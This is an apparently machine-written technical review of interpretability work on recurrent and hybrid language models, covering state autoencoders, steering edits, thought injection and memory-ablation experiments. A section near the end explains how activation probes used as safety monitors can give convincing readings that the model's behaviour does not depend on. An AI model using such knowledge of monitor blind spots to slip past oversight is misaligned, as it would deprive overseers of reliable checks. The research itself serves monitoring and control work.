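A residual feature has the wrong shape to be added to the state, so it can affect the state only through the residual stream. A flat feature fits into the state, but different queries can read out vectors in quite different directions, so the feature has no single effect on the output. With a rank-1 feature, every query returns a multiple of the same value vector.

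The reduction from 16,384 numbers per feature to 256 applies only to the decoder. With 2,048 features, a flat SAE has about 67 million parameters, and a rank-1 SAE with an ordinary encoder still has 34 million. Young also tried a smaller encoder that computes each coefficient by multiplying the state by one learned vector on each side, which cuts the total to 1.1 million. In one large sweep, the SAE with this encoder left 32 per cent of its features unused, compared with 80 per cent for the flat SAE. In a run with a smaller training budget, it left 93 per cent unused and the flat SAE 87 per cent.

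### An autoencoder for states

The title and abstract of *WriteSAE* speak of writes, but the SAE learns to reconstruct the state. Young subtracts the average state, flattens the result into a vector x, and minimises

‖x − (a_1 F_1 + a_2 F_2 + …)‖² + a penalty for unused features

where each F_i is a flattened rank-1 matrix v_i w_iᵀ and only the 32 largest coefficients a_i count. The training data were the states of single heads on 5,000 web texts of 1,024 tokens each.

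Because a state combines many writes, this objective does not force a feature to match any single write. The coefficient measures how much of the feature the state contains, whichever token put it there.

In the head that Young examined most closely, head 4 of layer 9, only 316 of the 2,048 features were active on held-out text. Young compared each active feature with the writes at the tokens where it was active, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and near 0 for unrelated ones. The 222 features that Young calls registers averaged 0.26, and the other 94, called bundles, were near 0. A similarity of 0.26 is far above chance for matrices of this size but leaves most of the write unexplained.

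Restricting features to rank 1 raises reconstruction error only slightly in some layers. The increase over a flat SAE was 8 per cent in layer 1 and 4 per cent in layer 9, but 75 per cent in layer 17.

### Replacing one write

Young's main test replaces a single write and lets the model continue. At a token where the SAE is active, the experimenter removes β_t v_t k_tᵀ from one head's state and inserts the feature with the largest coefficient, multiplied by that coefficient. A second run only deletes the write, and a third inserts a random rank-1 matrix with the same coefficient. The score is the KL divergence between the edited and original next-token distributions, which is 0 if they are identical. The table gives medians.

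| Layer | Positions | KL, feature | KL, deletion | KL, random | Feature beats deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 1,851 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1,500 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

The feature beat deletion at 92.4 per cent of all 4,851 positions. The positions in layer 9 came from only eight features, but a broader test of 87 features in the same head averaged 89.8 per cent. Across the 15 heads of layer 9 with active features, the rate ranged from 82.6 to 93.2 per cent.

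Young gives no unit for these KL values, but they are presumably in nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). The median gap between deletion and feature for registers is 0.68 nats in a later table, which matches the gap of 0.69 for layer 9. Values in nats would be very large for a change to one write in one head. Deleting a register's write did change the model's top prediction 70 per cent of the time in the later table, yet deleting every register write in the same head raised the loss by only 0.005 bits per token over 20 passages. Young also gives per-feature medians of 0.0004 to 0.0007 for registers, several hundred times smaller than the 0.40 in the table. The ranking of the three conditions doesn't depend on the unit, but the size of the effect remains unclear.

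The win rate is also easier to achieve than it sounds, because any improvement over deletion counts, however small. Deletion may also be an easy baseline to beat. When the experimenter removes β_t v_t k_tᵀ, Gated DeltaNet still erases the memory's old value for the key, but writes no new value in its place. A fairer control would also undo the erasure.

Two further results suggest that the feature isn't a substitute for the write in particular. Bundles, which hardly resemble the writes they replace, won 89.0 per cent of the time, and registers won 91.4 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Young also trained a flat SAE, took the rank-1 matrix closest to its reconstruction of the state, and rescaled that matrix to the size of the write. This replacement won 91.36 per cent of the time, compared with 91.25 per cent for the rank-1 SAE at the same positions.

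Inserting any matrix aligned with a direction in which the state is already large may do less harm than deletion. Random matrices did worse than deletion, so the direction matters. Inserting the leading rank-1 part of the state, without an SAE, would show whether the learned features add anything beyond that alignment.

### Predicting the change in a word's score

Young also derives a formula for how a rank-1 edit to the state changes the score of a later token. Suppose someone adds ε v wᵀ to the state at token t₀, where ε is a small number. The layer's later writes cancel in the difference D between the edited and unedited states, which follows

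D_s = α_s D_(s−1) (I − β_s k_s k_sᵀ)

After one step, D is

α ε v (w − β (w · k) k)ᵀ

The value direction v is unchanged, while w loses part of whatever it shares with the new key. If w is nearly at right angles to all the keys in between, only the decay matters, and

D_t ≈ G ε v wᵀ, where G = α_(t₀+1) … α_t

Reading this with the query q_t gives G ε (w · q_t) v. Young then multiplies by u_T, the row of the unembedding matrix for token T:

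change in the score of T ≈ ε G (w · q_t) (v · u_T)

The edit therefore has a large effect if it has not decayed much, the current query matches its key direction, and its value direction points towards the word.

This derivation keeps the keys on the right of each outer product, as Yang and colleagues do. Young writes the recurrence with keys on the left but keeps the readout S_t q_t, which is inconsistent. *A Persistent-State Dataflow Accelerator for Memory-Bound Linear Attention Decode on FPGA* (2026) also puts keys on the left but correctly transposes the state matrix before reading it. The state matrices in Qwen3.5-0.8B are square, so code that mixed up the two sides would still run.

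The last factor, v · u_T, has a more serious problem because the two vectors have different numbers of coordinates. The vector v has 128, one for each value coordinate of the head, while u_T has one for each coordinate of the residual stream. The layer's output projection W_O must first map v into the residual stream, so the factor should be (W_O v) · u_T. In an appendix, Young says that G absorbs this step along with the effects of later layers, but G is a single number, so it can't add coordinates to a vector or rotate it. Young does include the projection in the steering experiments, using the direction W_Oᵀ u_T scaled to length 1, but this still covers only the direct route from the layer to the output.

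The formula's reported median R² is 0.98, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. According to the appendix, Young fitted G by least squares, with a separate value for each combination of prompt, feature and output token, although the main text says that the formula has no fitted parameters. That much freedom could produce a good fit even if the other factors predicted little. Young's single-position steering test, which used a direction derived from the formula, is more informative. The score moved in the predicted direction in 84.6 per cent of 2,000 trials, but the correlation between predicted and measured changes was only 0.16, and R² was −0.06. The formula seems useful for choosing the sign of an edit but not its strength.

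### Making a chosen word appear

In the generation test, Young wrote the formula's direction for a target word into three consecutive states, at three times the size of the layer's own write. The model then generated 20 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token, and the edit counted as a success if the target appeared among them. For targets the unedited model ranked between 100th and 1,000th, the success rate rose from 33.3 to 100 per cent over 300 trials.

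In the easiest of Young's four groups, the target word appeared in 33.3 per cent of continuations without an edit, 66.7 per cent with an edit 1.5 times the write's size and 100 per cent with one three times its size. A word that appears in a third of unedited continuations isn't a difficult target, even if it starts at rank 100. Targets in the other three groups started at much lower ranks and never appeared, with or without the edit, so the rate over all four groups rose only from 8.3 to 25.0 per cent. The trials also covered few different cases, because Young used 30 prompts, five positions and eight targets, which gave each group of 300 trials about two target words. The exact thirds suggest that many trials were near repeats.

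For one register, erasing a feature by deleting the write at 150 tokens where it was active lowered the log-probability of the feature's preferred next token by a median of only 0.116 nats. That token's median rank was already about 68,000, so the change could hardly affect the text. Adding the feature at 150 other tokens had no significant effect.

In Qwen3.5-4B, amplifying features that were more active at sentence boundaries reduced the average number of line breaks in 400 tokens from 16.8 to 11.2. Young chose the amplification strength after seeing the results, but the effect remains after correcting for this. A similar attempt with features for proper nouns in another layer had no effect.

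Paulo and colleagues added steering vectors to the recurrent states of Mamba and RWKV-5 in 2024, before Young's generation test. Young cites their study but groups it with work on residual streams and hidden-state offsets, and believes the generation test is the first to steer a recurrent memory in a state-space or hybrid model. Young's test is newer in using a formula to choose a rank-1 edit for a particular word.

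### Failures on other models

Young reports several failures. The table shows how closely registers resembled the model's writes and how often features beat deletion (chance is 50 per cent).

| Model | Register similarity to writes | Features beat deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.262 | 89.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.152 | 48% |
| DeltaNet 1.3B | 0.997 | 48.3% |
| RWKV-7 1.5B | 0.180 | 45.3% |
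| Mamba-2 370M | 0.058 | 88.1% |

If the method worked because its features matched the writes, DeltaNet should have done best and Mamba-2 worst. DeltaNet has the same erasure as Gated DeltaNet but no decay. Young suggests that without decay, its state accumulates the whole history along one dominant direction, and a feature that matches the average write carries little information about the current one. DeltaNet's similarity figure also comes from only six features.

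The SAE's state reconstruction error on the 4B model was about a quarter of its error on the 0.8B model, so poor training is an unlikely explanation for the lower success rate at 4B. Young concludes that an SAE can get better at reconstructing states without its features becoming better substitutes for writes, and suggests a training objective aimed at the writes. In an appendix, Young still claims a success rate above 89 per cent at every Qwen size, which the 4B result contradicts.

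Mamba-2 did well in the replacement test but not in generation. Over 3,600 trials, the same kind of edit didn't make target words appear any more often. The score formula had an R² of −0.07.

The features also change from one training run to the next. When Young retrained the SAE with different random seeds, fewer than 1 per cent of features had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.9, although the numbers of registers and bundles stayed within about 12 per cent. One run produced one feature for delimiters next to list numerals and another for newly introduced proper nouns. A researcher who built a monitor on either feature couldn't count on finding that feature again after retraining the SAE.

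### Mamba-2 also writes an outer product

Young explains the differences between models by the form of their writes. In this account, Gated DeltaNet and DeltaNet add rank-1 outer products, RWKV-7 adds rank-2 matrices, and Mamba-2 updates a diagonal state. The account of Mamba-2 is wrong. Dao and Gu describe the decay matrix A_t as a single number times the identity, but that is a statement about how the layer shrinks its old state. Yang and colleagues give the whole update as

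S_t = α_t S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ

*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same equation in different notation. Mamba-2's write is therefore a rank-1 outer product, like Gated DeltaNet's, and Young's random control for Mamba-2 is also an outer product. Mamba-2 lacks Gated DeltaNet's erasure, but the two writes have the same rank, so rank can't explain why the models' features behave differently.

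The error makes the Mamba-2 result hard to interpret, because Young describes both the write and the feature that replaced it as diagonal. If the code follows that description, the test didn't replace the model's actual write. Rank-1 features should still suit Mamba-2 without modification. A head of Mamba-2 2.7B stores a 64 × 128 matrix, so a feature would need 192 decoder weights instead of 8,192.

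### Learning a layer's input and output

The 2026 blog post *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits* avoids the need for matrix features by working with a layer's input and output, which are ordinary vectors, instead of its state. It adapts transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing one activation. A MambaCoder reads the residual vector that enters a Mamba layer and predicts the layer's output as a sum of a few features.

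The experiment used a four-layer Mamba model trained on simple children's stories. After the prompt "I'm so", the model predicted words such as "excited". When a sentence about eating toast came before the prompt, it predicted "hungry", and one feature in layer 1 became strongly active. Artificially activating that feature made "hungry" the top prediction without the toast sentence, and turned stories that began "Once Upon a Time" towards food and cooking. The post traces the feature back through one channel of layer 0 to the word "eat".

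This is good evidence that the feature affects the output, but it comes from one feature in a very small model. The post also gives no figures for how well MambaCoders reconstruct layer outputs. Some error is unavoidable, because the layer's output also depends on its recurrent state, which a MambaCoder doesn't receive. In layer 0, where the residual vector is only the current token's embedding, a MambaCoder can't use context at all.

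To trace information between tokens, the post uses Mamba's implicit attention and treats the convolution and the gate as simple rescaling. The post describes this as a rough approximation, justified only if the recurrence does most of the mixing between tokens. In the Mamba models that write a name or a word pair to the state one token late, this trace would attribute the information to the wrong token. The printed formula also omits the projection from the layer's channels to the residual stream, much as the *WriteSAE* formula does.

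### Released autoencoders for hybrid models

Several SAEs released for Qwen3.5, a family of hybrid models with Gated DeltaNet layers, were trained on the residual stream. The largest set is *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the Qwen Team. *REINS-SAE* accompanies an EMNLP 2026 paper on steering refusal, and *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18* is a smaller release on Hugging Face.

| Release | Qwen3.5 models | Site | Layers |
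|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen-Scope* | 2B, 9B, 27B and 35B-A3B | Residual stream | All |
| *REINS-SAE* | 2B and 4B | Residual stream | All 32 in the 4B model |
| *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE* | 4B | Residual stream | 18 |
| *WriteSAE* | 0.8B, 4B and 27B | Recurrent state, one head at a time | Selected |

Releasing an SAE for a hybrid model doesn't by itself show that the SAE works well. *Qwen-Scope* gives two examples of steering, but both used the older Qwen3 models. One suppressed a feature for Chinese that had caused unwanted language mixing, and the other activated a feature for classical Chinese. The layer-18 release reports that its SAE explained about 87 per cent of the variance on code and reasoning prompts, and that steering confirmed the effect of one feature.

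Released SAEs exist for both the stream and the state of the 4B model, so researchers could compare the two sites without training anything new. Young's comparison doesn't settle the matter because it used an SAE on an attention output in layer 15 of the 0.8B model and compared how closely features matched their training activations, without testing which SAE gave better control of the text.

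## Whether the site that reads best also steers best

Wang and Reid's experiments mostly suggest that the residual stream is a better place to steer a Mamba model than the recurrent state, even though lenses recovered more concepts from the state in their tests. The steering results depend heavily on the form of the edit.

A concept can be readable at a site without affecting the model's answer, and an edit there can make a word more likely in the output without changing what the model infers. If a lens or a probe recovers "France" from the model's state, the concept is readable there. If replacing France with Canada at that site makes the model more likely to write "Canada", the edit changes the output. If the model also answers "Ottawa" when asked for the country's capital, it has used the edited concept in further reasoning.

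### Two ways to replace a concept

The edits use the Jacobian lens, which gives each word a direction in the stream or the state. Let x be the activation, a the unit direction of the concept to remove (the source), and b the unit direction of the concept to insert (the target).

Coordinate exchange comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It swaps the amounts of the two concepts and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. With directions of length 1, the exchange is a reflection:

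x_exchange = x − 2 (d · x) / (d · d) × d, where d = b − a

Wang and Reid propose sign-guarded steering instead:

x_guarded = x + |a · x| (b − a)

Without the absolute value, this becomes an older edit, here called the signed edit:

x_signed = x + (a · x)(b − a)

Gurnee and colleagues define a swap as an exchange in their methods section, but their example of turning "Soccer" into "Rugby" describes the signed edit. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "swap" alone which one an experimenter used.

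A two-dimensional example shows how much the choice matters. Let a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), so that a vector's first coordinate is the amount of the source and its second is the amount of the target.

| Activation | After exchange | After guarded steering | After signed edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| (1, 3) | (3, 1) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| (−2, 1) | (1, −2) | (−4, 3) | (0, −1) |

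All three edits increase the target on (3, 1), where the source is larger. On (1, 3), where the target is larger, exchange reduces it. On (−2, 1), where the source is negative, exchange and the signed edit reduce the target, and only guarded steering increases it. In general, guarded steering raises the target relative to the source by 2|a · x|(1 − a · b), which is never negative.

Repeating the edits makes the difference between exchange and guarded steering larger. Wang and Reid edit every token of the prompt throughout the middle half of the layers, so each edit acts on activations that earlier edits have already changed. Exchanging (3, 1) twice gives (3, 1) again. Guarded steering turns (−2, 1) into (−4, 3) and then into (−8, 7), doubling the source's negative value each time. In a real model the directions are not at right angles and differ between layers, so neither pattern will hold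 exactly. But exchange still partly undoes itself while guarded steering can build up, so the two methods test the same site very differently.

### Naming the new concept

The simplest test, which Wang and Reid call verbal report, measures whether an edit changes the output. The prompt contains a few short questions with answers, such as a request for a fruit answered with "Grape", and ends by asking for another item, such as a country. In one trial, Mamba-1 would normally answer "Canada" and the target was "Brazil". Every target belongs to the right category but starts outside the model's ten most likely next tokens. The edit succeeds if it moves the target into the top five.

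For the recurrent models and the hybrid Nemotron-3.5, the table gives results from editing the stream and the state together. Pythia has no recurrent state, so the edits apply to its stream alone.

| Model | Exchange | Guarded steering | Signed edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 242 of 399 (61%) | 298 of 399 (75%) | 399 of 399 (100%) |
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 85 of 446 (19%) | 426 of 446 (96%) | 446 of 446 (100%) |
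| Mamba-2 2.7B | 114 of 335 (34%) | 333 of 335 (99%) | 47 of 335 (14%) |
| Mamba-3 SISO 1.5B | 207 of 728 (28%) | 677 of 728 (93%) | 703 of 728 (97%) |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 130 of 621 (21%) | 621 of 621 (100%) | 583 of 621 (94%) |

Which models can be steered most reliably depends on the edit. Exchange works on Pythia three times as often as on Mamba-1, so testing it alone would suggest that the technique transfers badly. With guarded steering, all four models with a recurrent state do better than Pythia. With the signed edit, Pythia and Mamba-1 both reach 100 per cent and only Mamba-2 does badly. The reversal between exchange and guarded steering doesn't depend on the top-five cutoff. If the target has to become the single most likely token, exchange succeeds on 31 per cent of trials for Pythia and 4 per cent for Mamba-1, while guarded steering succeeds on 63 per cent for Pythia and 90 per cent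 for Mamba-1.

The table can't be used to rank the architectures, because each model has its own set of trials. Eligibility depends on the model's tokens and on its answers before the edit. The edits also differ in size from each other and from model to model. The difference in sites matters less for the reversal, because Mamba-1 shows the same pattern when only its stream is edited, with 87 successes under exchange and 417 under guarded steering.

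The signed and guarded edits are identical wherever a · x is positive. Mamba-2's rise from 47 successes to 333 must therefore start where a · x is negative, so the activation points away from the source direction. There, guarded steering pushes the target up and the source further down whether or not the source was present, so it doesn't really replace one concept with another. The edit's direction still matters, because random edits of the same size brought the target into Mamba-2's top five on at most 4 of 335 trials.

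Editing each site separately gives a more direct answer to whether the best place to read is also the best place to steer.

| Model | Exchange, stream | Exchange, state | Guarded, stream | Guarded, state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 (446 trials) | 87 | 31 | 417 | 290 |
| Mamba-2 (335) | 120 | 1 | 291 | 258 |
| Mamba-3 SISO (728) | 209 | 7 | 713 | 662 |
| Nemotron-3.5 (621) | 121 | 0 | 605 | 489 |

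Steering a model to name a chosen word worked better through the stream than through the state in every comparison, even though the state had been easier to read in all three Mamba models. The comparison is imperfect because edits of the same size may not be equivalent in the stream and the state. In Nemotron, the edits also covered 27 layers of the stream but only 12 recurrent states.

Guarded edits to the state succeeded on 65 to 91 per cent of trials, so the state can influence what the model writes. In Mamba-2, reversing the direction of these edits gave no successes and lowered the target's rank on all 335 trials. Exchanges on the same states had results close to zero, which alone would probably have suggested that the state has no influence. I suspect these results are largely due to repeating the exchange at successive tokens, because a slowly decaying state still contains most of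 the last exchange when the next one reverses it. Applying the exchange at a single token would test this.

Editing both sites isn't always better than editing one. In the trial with Canada and Brazil, a guarded edit to the stream made Brazil the most likely next token, and a guarded edit to the state moved it to second place. With both edits together, Brazil fell to rank 11,560 and Mamba-1's most likely output was the fragment "b". Two edits meant to have the same effect can evidently push the model too far from its normal range.

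### Answering with the new concept

Wang and Reid also ran 90 two-hop trials to test whether a model uses an edited concept. In each trial, the model has to work out a concept that the prompt doesn't name and then answer a question about it. If the edit changes Einstein to Newton and the question asks for the person's first name, the right answer becomes "Isaac", and "Newton" counts as a failure.

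The table gives the number of successes out of 90. Where there are three numbers, they are for edits to the stream, the state and both. The unedited column counts trials where the model already gave the answer the edit was meant to produce.

| Model | Unedited | Exchange | Guarded steering | Signed edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (stream only) | 2 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Mamba-1 | 1 | 7 / 1 / 6 | 5 / 1 / 4 | 10 / 1 / 11 |
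| Mamba-2 | 1 | 7 / 1 / 7 | 12 / 2 / 6 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Mamba-3 SISO | 1 | 6 / 1 / 6 | 0 / 16 / 0 | 3 / 12 / 14 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 0 | 16 / 0 / 15 | 16 / 5 / 1 | 31 / 0 / 31 |

Mamba-2 has the widest gap between reading and use. Its state was the easier site to read, but signed edits there produced the requested answer on 1 of 90 trials, no more than without an edit. Guarded steering, which had worked on 77 per cent of the naming trials, raised this only to 2 of 90. Wang and Reid also removed up to ten readable directions from the state at each edited layer and token. All 37 answers that had been correct stayed correct, so the removed directions weren't necessary for those answers. Mamba-2 may have used the stream's copy of the concepts instead, or information in the state that those directions didn't cover.

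In Mamba-3 the state was the better site to steer. Guarded edits to the state alone succeeded on 16 trials, while edits to the stream alone or to both sites never succeeded. In one trial the edit changed an elephant to a snake, which should have changed the answer to "tongue". Editing the state produced "tongue", but editing both sites produced "snake". In 11 of the 16 trials where the state edit succeeded, editing both sites made the model name the new concept instead of answering the question about it. This interference depends on the type of edit, since the signed edit succeeded on 14 trials when applied to both sites and 12 when applied to the state alone.

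The results also depend on the version of the lens. These edits to the state use the full-path lens. When Wang and Reid made signed edits with the readout-only lens instead, the count for Mamba-3's state rose from 12 to 19. For Mamba-1, it rose from 1 to 7, with the same 33 layers edited under both lenses.

The failures also differ between edits. After a failed exchange, the model usually began with the same token as without the edit, so the exchange may have been too weak. Guarded steering of both sites or, in Pythia, of the stream often produced the edited concept, on 37 of 90 trials for Mamba-2 and on 55 to 74 for the others. The source of the directions may explain this. The Jacobian lens finds directions that make the model more likely to produce a word, and a strong push along one of them may outweigh the effect of the question. Wang and Reid don't settle on a cause, because their saved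 outputs can't separate this explanation from damage to the relation that the question asks about.

Many failures also occurred because the questions were too hard for the models. Without an edit, Pythia answered only 19 of the 90 correctly, the three Mamba models 20 to 27, and Nemotron 49. On the questions each model could answer, signed edits to both sites (or to Pythia's stream) produced the requested new answer for 6 of 19 with Pythia, 6 of 20 with Mamba-1, 11 of 27 with Mamba-3 and 29 of 49 with Nemotron. They never succeeded with Mamba-2, though exchange did on 5 of 25. These samples are small, but they suggest that the recurrent models can use an edited concept about as often as a transformer of similar size. Larger models may do better. Wang and Reid quote a result of 47 of 90 for Qwen3.6-27B under the signed edit, taken from their earlier paper, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian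 Lens* (2026).

A related test replaces a concept that the prompt does name, such as France in a question about its capital. Wang and Reid compared guarded steering with exchange 52 times across this test and the two-hop test. Guarded steering was clearly better in 4 comparisons and exchange in 7, and the other 41 were inconclusive. In the naming test, all 26 comparisons favoured guarded steering. An experimenter who tuned an edit on naming would therefore learn little about which edit works best for reasoning.

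### Injecting a word into the state

Another experiment adds a word's direction to the activations without removing anything. In the prompt, the experimenters tell the model that a researcher may have injected a thought and ask what the thought is about. They also write the start of the model's answer, which says that it has detected a thought and stops just before the word that would name it. They then check whether the injected word is the most likely next token.

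| Model | Injected into the stream | Injected into the state |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 2 of 99 | – |
| Mamba-1 | 0 of 99 | 0 of 99 |
| Mamba-2 | 0 of 99 | 4 of 99 |
| Mamba-3 SISO | 6 of 101 | 49 of 101 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 0 of 99 | 93 of 99 |

Nemotron's result shows that a word injected into the recurrent state can reach the output even when the same kind of injection into the stream fails. It doesn't show that the model detects the injection, because the supplied text already says it did. The injections were also large, eight times the average activation size.

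Success at naming an injected word doesn't predict success at the other tests. Nemotron named the injected word almost every time, but signed edits to its state never redirected a two-hop answer. Mamba-1 never named the injected word, although guarded edits to its state brought the target into the top five on 290 of 446 naming trials. The ranking of the four models with a recurrent state therefore depends on whether an experimenter injects a word, swaps one word for another or asks a question about the result.

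### The same gap in transformers

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found that transformers have the same gap between changing an output and changing a computation, so none of this counts against recurrent models in particular.

Their study begins with a case where an edit does change what the model computes from. They fine-tuned a 7B transformer to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one, including a bit that depends on the order of the moves. At the token that states the current bit, they changed the residual vector to represent the opposite value but left the written text alone. On trials where the original and edited bits should lead to different next states, the model wrote the state that follows from the edited bit 80 per cent of the time in one version of the task and 91 per cent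 in another, compared with about 2 per cent after control edits.

Changing the next move while keeping the edit fixed usually changed the model's answer to match the new move. An edit that merely favoured one answer would have favoured it whatever move came next, so this is good evidence that the model was computing from the edited bit. In models not trained on intermediate states, a probe could read the bit equally well, which is unsurprising because the bit was also written in the text. But editing the bit did not reliably affect what those models computed next.

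Shih and colleagues then examined ordinary steering in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt contained ten worked examples of a task, either changing verbs to the past tense or translating English into Spanish. In one version, they shuffled the answers among the examples. They built a steering vector from attention outputs on the correct prompts and added it to the final token of a shuffled prompt to restore the right answer. The table gives each edit's effect as a percentage of the effect of copying in the correct prompt's activations at every remaining layer.

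| Edit at the chosen layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at its usual size | 54 | 82 |
| Steering vector at the size of the natural difference | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Activation copied from the correct prompt | 1.4 | −1.5 |

The natural difference is the distance between the model's own activations on the correct and shuffled prompts. The effective steering vectors were 77 times that size in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. They changed the answer without recreating the model's normal activation for the task. Direction didn't matter very much in Qwen, where an equally large vector made for the other task had an effect of 67 per cent. Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, so this pattern may not hold generally.

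Gurnee and colleagues found a similar mismatch within a single site in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They split each concept's residual-stream vector into a part made up of Jacobian-lens directions and a remainder. The remainder contained about 93 per cent of the vector's variance, but swapping it brought the target into the top five on only 5 per cent of trials, compared with 59 per cent for the lens part at the same size. A probe trained on the whole vector could easily rely on the remainder, which has little effect on what Claude reports.

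### Probes for monitoring and steering for control

A monitoring site needs to give readings that correlate with the behaviour they are meant to predict, even if steering there works poorly. The poor two-hop results are therefore no reason to rule out probing Mamba-2's state. A probe there could still show that a model retains an early instruction, though not that it is about to act on it.

A convincing probe can lead people to the wrong explanation. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained small transformers to find the digit at position D of a number N written in base B. The formula for the digit divides N by B^D, and probes recovered this quotient almost perfectly at the token that gives D. But when Darade and Thorat replaced what the output tokens read from that token with values from another run, the answer changed only if that run had a different D. A different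 N or B had no effect, although it would have changed the quotient. A monitor on the quotient would have looked excellent even though the answer didn't use the quotient by that route.

The best check on a monitor is therefore to count its false alarms in cases where the concept is readable but the behaviour differs. The monitor also needs rechecking after any further training, because if the model doesn't act on the readable copy of the concept, training could change the behaviour without changing that copy.

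Steering has to meet a higher standard, which depends on its purpose. Changing the output is enough to make a model write in French, but making it follow a different instruction through a long task requires an edit that affects what the model computes at each later step. Naming tests can badly overstate that kind of control. In Nemotron, guarded edits to both sites succeeded on all 621 naming trials but only 1 of 90 two-hop trials. A researcher choosing a site should test it on the behaviour that matters, with more than one form of edit, and try the stream and the state separately before combining them.

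A version of Shih and colleagues' changed-move test on a recurrent model would settle the matter. An experimenter could run Mamba on a passage about France, save all its recurrent states and convolution buffers, and replace France with Canada once in that saved memory. The model would then process separate questions about the country's capital, currency and continent, starting each time from the same edited memory. Anthropic describes this kind of reuse in Claude, which can apply one active concept, such as France, to all three questions. If the answers change to Ottawa, the Canadian dollar and North America, the model is using the edited concept. If it writes "Canada" each time, the edit has only made that word more likely.

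Wang and Reid propose part of this test, a comparison of naming and question answering on the same pairs of concepts, with edit sizes fixed in advance. The test should include only questions the model answers correctly when the passage really is about Canada. A full version would compare edits to the state with edits to the stream while the model reads the passage, and repeat the stream edits on a transformer. If state edits changed the answers more reliably, that would support reading and steering in the same place. If stream edits did better, that would be a good reason to read from the state and steer through the stream. If both failed in Mamba but stream edits worked in a comparable transformer, that would be the first good evidence here of a problem specific to recurrent models.

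## How attention layers change the choice in hybrid models

A pure Mamba or RWKV model has only one kind of long-term memory, so the main choice is between that memory and the residual stream. Many current open models with recurrent layers also contain attention layers, so they have both recurrent states and a KV cache as memories. These hybrids include Qwen3.5, IBM's Granite-4.0-H, Falcon-H1 and NVIDIA's Nemotron models, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the design to 550 billion parameters. Editing one memory of a hybrid leaves the other intact, and the model may still use the old information stored there.

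| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24 (Gated DeltaNet) | 8 | One attention layer after every three recurrent layers |
| Granite-4.0-H 1B and 7B | 36 (Mamba-2) | 4 | Long runs of recurrent layers between attention layers |
| Nemotron-H-8B | 24 (Mamba-2) | 4 | Separate feed-forward layers in between |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 23 (Mamba-2) | 6 | Separate feed-forward layers in between |
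| Falcon-H1-0.5B | 36 (Mamba-2) | 36 | Both side by side in every block |

In Qwen3.5, Granite, Nemotron-H and Nemotron 3 Nano, attention makes up between 10 and 25 per cent of the layers that move information between tokens. The layer counts come from *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) for Qwen3.5 and Granite, *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) for Nemotron-H, and *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) for Nemotron 3 Nano. In Falcon-H1, each block instead runs a recurrent path and an attention path on the same input and adds their outputs, according to *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026).

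### Keeping one memory and dropping the other

*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tests what each memory carries from one part of a prompt to the next, using a four-step split-prefill procedure.

1. They cut a prompt into a context, such as a list of facts or an instruction, and a question.
2. The model reads the context once, and they save its KV cache and its recurrent states. They count the short-convolution buffers as part of the recurrent memory.
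3. They start again with an empty memory and load the KV cache alone, the recurrent memory alone, or both.
4. The model reads the question and answers it, updating both memories as usual.

The table gives the percentage of successful answers on four tasks. In the dictionary task, the context lists 15 to 30 keys with their values, and the model must give the value of one key. In the list task, it must give the item at a given position. In the language task, the context includes an instruction to answer only in a certain language, and the question is in English. In the persona task, the context describes a character such as a pirate or a samurai, and another language model judges whether the answer to a neutral question fits the character.

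| Task | Qwen3.5-4B, both | KV cache only | Recurrent only | Falcon-H1-3B, both | KV cache only | Recurrent only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 100 | 89 | 0 | 100 | 64 | 0 |
| List | 100 | 98 | 0 | 96 | 83 | 0 |
| Language | 97 | 1 | 70 | 94 | 1 | 79 |
| Persona | 69 | 14 | 49 | 71 | 6 | 28 |

The models could retrieve exact items only from the KV cache, while how they answered depended mostly on the recurrent memory. Afendulev and colleagues checked for each model that loading the recurrent memory changed the output, so the failure to retrieve exact items from it wasn't caused by the software not using it. Three other hybrids, Kimi-Linear-48B, Olmo-Hybrid-7B and Jamba2-3B, showed the same pattern.

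The larger Falcon models fit this pattern less well. In Falcon-H1-34B, the recurrent memory alone gave 41 per cent on the language task, compared with 25 per cent for the KV cache. On the persona task, the KV cache did better, with 33 per cent against 18. Qwen3.5-27B still fit the pattern, so size alone doesn't explain the change.

The KV cache can also hold an instruction that the model fails to follow. With only the KV cache loaded, Qwen3.5-9B named the requested language in English 90 per cent of the time when asked to, but it answered in that language only 1 per cent of the time in the language task.

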